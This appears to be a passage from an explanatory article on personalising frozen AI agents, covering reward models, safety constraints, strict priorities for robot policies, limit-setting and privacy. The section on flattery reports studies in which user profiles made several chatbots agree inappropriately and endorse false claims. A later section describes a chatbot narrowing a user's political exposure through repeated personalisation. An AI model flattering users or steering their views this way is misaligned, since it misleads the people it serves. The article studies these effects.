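The preference model may also cause harm. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a separate reward model for each user, then tested whether it still preferred good answers to bad ones. Safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20 per cent with two synthetic datasets in which users often disagreed, but hardly changed with real summaries on which people mostly agreed. The researchers changed the reward models' weights, but a frozen chatbot that used one of these models to rerank its replies would still be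 more likely to pick an unsafe reply.

### Flattery

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations to study flattery. Thirty-eight people used a chatbot for two weeks, making an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal disputes, with and without information from these conversations, and measured how often the advice avoided saying the user had done anything wrong.

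A short memory profile of the user increased this kind of flattery by 45 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent in GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout changed significantly with the full conversations but not with the profile, and GPT 5.1 did not change significantly with either. Llama also became 15 per cent more flattering after synthetic conversations unrelated to the user, so part of its change came from having a long context of any kind.

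Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented users. They counted only inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user had little effect.

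These figures probably overstate the effect in everyday use, because the researchers wrote each message to draw agreement from that invented user. But the variation between models is encouraging, because it means a model can use a profile without becoming much more flattering. The increase was also smaller, at 2.42 points, when 32,000 tokens of unrelated maths, science and coding separated the profile from the message. A developer could leave the profile out when someone asks for facts or criticism, and still use it for tone and format.

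### Filters and constraints

The simplest technical limit is the hard filter described earlier, which rules out forbidden actions completely. A constraint is more flexible because it limits the average amount of harm. Let c(a) be the safety cost of action a and d the highest acceptable average. The developer wants to

maximise Σ π(a) u(a) − β · KL(π ‖ π_frozen), subject to Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ d.

The solution is the exponential formula with a penalty subtracted from the preference score:

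π_new(a) = π_frozen(a) · exp[(u(a) − ν c(a))/β] / Z.

The program raises ν from zero until the average cost meets the limit. Suppose that, for the impatient passenger, cutting into a tight gap has a cost of 1, every other action has a cost of 0, and the limit is 0.05. The required ν is then about 2.3.

| Action | Frozen policy | Preference only | Average limit | Hard filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
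| Stay in lane | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Move into a wide gap | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cut into a tight gap | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0 |

Over 50 such decisions, the car with the average limit would still cut into a tight gap two or three times. An average limit is therefore better suited to harms that are tolerable in small amounts, such as brake wear, than to collisions.

The cost also has to come from somewhere. An existing method called Safe RLHF fits one model to people's preferences and another to their judgements of harm, then trains a policy for high reward and limited cost. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, point out that errors in both models can build up over a long task. Their method, PreSa, collects the same two kinds of information but trains the policy directly, without a reward model or a cost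 model:

minimise the average of −ln P(user's choice), subject to the average of P(correct safety label) ≥ δ.

Both probabilities are computed from the policy. A recorded segment counts as safe if the policy raises the likelihood of its actions, relative to a reference policy, by more than it does on average across segments. During training, a multiplier like ν gives the safety labels more weight whenever the condition fails.

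In one experiment, people labelled simulated drives through intersections and U-turns, and later judged drives by the trained policies without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated 85 per cent of PreSa's drives as safe, compared with 63 per cent for Safe RLHF and 77 per cent for a policy trained on a single overall preference that mixed safety with task performance. With about 60 drives per method, PreSa's lead over Safe RLHF is probably real, but its lead over the single-preference policy could be due to chance.

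PreSa traded reward for safety. On a set of simulated ball and drone tasks, it received only about half as much reward as Safe RLHF, but its average safety cost was 0.29, well under the limit of 1, while Safe RLHF's was 1.71. PreSa's constraint applies to recorded segments, not to what the policy does when it runs, and on some other tasks the running policy exceeded the limit. PreSa trains new weights, so it isn't a method for frozen agents, but its practice of asking users separately what they like and what they consider safe carries over to them.

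### Strict priorities

Developers often combine preference and safety in one weighted sum, so a large enough benefit to the user can outweigh any amount of danger.

Suppose a car is behind a slow lorry and can only overtake on a blind bend. Overtaking there has a danger score of 1, and the developer gives danger a weight of 5. Each minute saved is worth 1 point, and waiting scores zero.

| Situation | Minutes saved | Danger | Score for overtaking | Weighted sum | Strict ordering |
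|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry turns off soon | 3 | 1 | −2 | Wait | Wait |
| Lorry stays ahead for miles | 12 | 1 | +7 | Overtake | Wait |

The bend is equally dangerous in both situations. A safety weight of 20 would make the car wait both times, but the car would still overtake if that saved 25 minutes. A fixed weight protects safety only if the developer knows the largest possible benefit of taking the risk.

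A strict (lexicographic) ordering ranks options by safety first and uses preference only to break ties. Taken literally, it would make the car wait an hour to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. In practice, the developer sets a tolerance and treats options as tied if their difference in safety is within it. Each decision can then give up a little safety for preference, so the tolerance has to be small enough that the total loss over a whole drive is acceptable.

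In *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, Yixuan Jia and Jonathan How apply this to frozen robot policies. Let g be the higher-priority cost and f the cost of violating the preference, so that lower is better for both. The program adjusts each planned path by moving it along −d, where d is the direction closest to the preference's own gradient that still lowers g fast enough:

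minimise ½‖d − ∇f‖², subject to ∇g · d ≥ φ.

The required rate φ is never negative and is zero once g is zero. The solution is

d = ∇f + λ∇g, where λ = max[(φ − ∇f · ∇g) / ‖∇g‖², 0].

For example, let ∇f = (1, 0), ∇g = (−1, 1) and φ = 0.2. Following the preference alone would raise g, because ∇f · ∇g is −1. The formula gives λ = 0.6 and d = (0.4, 0.6), which lowers both costs. A weighted sum would use the same λ everywhere, whereas this formula sets λ to zero whenever the preference already agrees with the priority.

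The program then filters the adjusted candidates in the same order. It first keeps those whose g is within a tolerance of the lowest g, then narrows these to the ones with nearly the lowest f.

Jia and How tested the method on a simulated delivery robot with 60 routes, repeated three times. The robot's first priority was to avoid ground it couldn't cross, such as high kerbs, and its second was to keep off residents' lawns. They tried 12 settings of a weighted sum on a few routes and ran the best three in full.

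| Method | Routes completed (of 60) | Metres on lawn per route | Failures at high steps | Metres driven per route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 44.3 | 9.24 | 12.0 | 27.2 |
| Strict selection only | 48.0 | 7.01 | 9.0 | 27.2 |
| Weighted sums | 49.7–51.0 | 6.34–6.84 | 5.7–8.3 | 27.4–27.7 |
| Strict guidance and selection | 56.0 | 2.60 | 2.0 | 36.9 |

The strict method did better on both costs, but its routes were about 9 metres longer. Its guidance also created routes that the frozen policy hadn't proposed. These routes were safer here, but testing the frozen policy alone couldn't have shown that.

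A well-chosen weight did just as well on robot-arm tasks, where the costs stayed within a narrower range, but it took more tuning. In one obstacle test, the researchers varied each method's setting from 0.001 to 1,000 in tenfold steps. The weighted sum succeeded every time only at 1, while the strict method did so at 0.1 and every higher value. *LexiSafe* (2026) trains a new policy offline in order of priority, and reports that its weighted alternative failed to produce a satisfactory policy at any of the crash weights tested.

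Strict guidance can also fail. It keeps g from rising only if the steps are small enough, and it accounts only for the path just ahead. In three of the 180 runs, it led the robot into an area the robot could not get out of. It also enforces whatever order the developer chose, and ranking residents' lawns second was a judgement about other people's property.

### Who sets the limits

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues proposed layered limits in *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023). The law would set the outermost limits, the organisation that provides the model could add its own, and users could personalise the model within both. In effect, the law would have strict priority over the provider, and the provider over the user. Their 2024 article on the benefits, risks and bounds of personalised alignment treats who decides as an open question.

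Guan and colleagues also give common standards priority. In their scheme, personal preferences count only within the limits set by the universal values of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They acknowledge the main objection, that central control over a model's goals risks imposing its makers' values on everyone.

One of their examples shows how hard the boundary is to draw. When asked what happens after death, their ideal chatbot gives a non-religious user a biological account and tells a Christian user that death is a transition to eternal life. Both answers may be helpful, but a chatbot that asserts each as fact to a different person isn't really being honest with both. It could instead explain what Christians believe. Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid part of the problem by putting religious and value-based claims in a separate category, because evidence can't settle them the way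 it can settle a factual error.

Common standards can also fail people with unusual tastes. In the reward-model study by Dong and colleagues, one of eight simulated users agreed with the majority on only 33 per cent of comparisons. A reward model trained on everyone's choices failed to capture this user's preferences, but an individual model did capture them. A developer who treated every departure from the majority as a safety problem would remove much of the reason to personalise.

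But user feedback leaves out other people the agent affects, such as a pedestrian near a self-driving car or the other person in a quarrel that a user asks a chatbot about. The case for letting users decide is therefore strongest when they alone bear the consequences, and it weakens as more of the consequences fall on others. This supports firm limits for all users on danger to third parties, and wider, adjustable limits on the risks users take for themselves. The law is a reasonable source for the firm limits, although it changes slowly and differs between countries. Providers will have to fill the gaps, and they have a commercial interest in favouring paying users over third parties.

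Setting different safety limits for different users is also difficult, because the system needs more information about each user and can misjudge them. Luo and colleagues argue that safety should depend on the person, which makes sense for children. But they also warn that treating a young child as less capable could hold back the child's development, and that mistaking an older child for an adult could expose them to harmful material.

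### When the agent shapes the preference

An agent can also change what its user wants. Jain and colleagues asked participants to rate how closely a model's political explanations reflected their own views. When the model could infer those views from earlier conversations, the ratings were about 0.25 to 0.5 points higher on a four-point scale. The study didn't test whether anyone's views changed, but Luo and colleagues warn that this kind of adaptation can create a feedback loop in which the system strengthens a bias and then learns from the result.

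Collecting offline feedback only once limits the feedback loop between the agent and the user. The user judged recordings made before the personalised agent existed, so that agent can't have influenced the answers. The fitting also doesn't reward the agent for making the user easier to please later. The personalised agent may still change the user over the following years, but the preference model won't be updated to reflect this.

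Repeated rounds of personalisation restore the feedback loop, and they can push an agent further towards a user's preferences even if the user never changes. Suppose a frozen chatbot explains political questions from each of two sides equally often, and a user's comparisons give her own side a weight of 0.41. With β = 1, the personalised chatbot takes her side 60 per cent of the time. If the developer uses this version as the new base and applies the same weight again, the share rises to 69 per cent, and after five rounds it is 88 per cent. Starting each refit from the original frozen model would keep the share at 60 per cent, which is a good reason to keep that model.

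Refitting from the original model doesn't prevent the chatbot from changing the user's preferences. If reading mostly her own side doubles the weight to 0.81, a refit from the original model also gives 69 per cent. The developer can't tell from the fitted weight whether she changed her mind for good reasons or because the chatbot had stopped showing her the alternatives. A developer could continue to show every user some unpersonalised answers, to preserve their choice and provide a comparison. Preferences that drift still require refits, so the aim should be to limit the feedback loop between the chatbot's answers and the user's preferences.

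### What others can learn from a stored profile

Even a preference profile of a few numbers can reveal private facts. A feeding robot's setting for small, slow mouthfuls may point to a medical condition. The adaptive speed control of Schwager and colleagues stores a speed for each place where a driver corrected it, creating a partial record of where that person drives. A latent vector is harder to read, but anyone who has the vector and the frozen model can run them together and see how the agent behaves.

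Conversation histories reveal more than people state outright. Jain and colleagues report that 71 per cent of participants rated GPT 4.1 Mini's inferences about their political views, based on two weeks of ordinary use, as at least somewhat accurate. For Claude Sonnet 4 the figure was 45 per cent. Luo and colleagues note that retrieving personal records and inserting them into prompts creates further opportunities for leaks, and that people who come to trust a personalised chatbot may disclose more to it.

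Keeping the profile on the user's device reduces the number of people who can see it. Storing the fitted weights and deleting the comparisons behind them also helps, although the developer then can't refit the model if it turns out to be wrong. Adding random noise can also hide individual answers, but it works poorly for one person's small dataset. In the earlier lane example, changing one answer out of ten moved the weight from 1.39 to 0.85. Noise large enough to hide that change would be of a similar size and would spoil the personalisation.

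Frozen weights make it easier to delete a user's data. If all of that data is in a separate profile, the developer can erase the profile and the base policy retains nothing about the user. Erasing the profile is not enough if the developer also used that person's comparisons to train shared features, as reward factorisation does with its training users. Removing that person's influence would then mean retraining the shared features.
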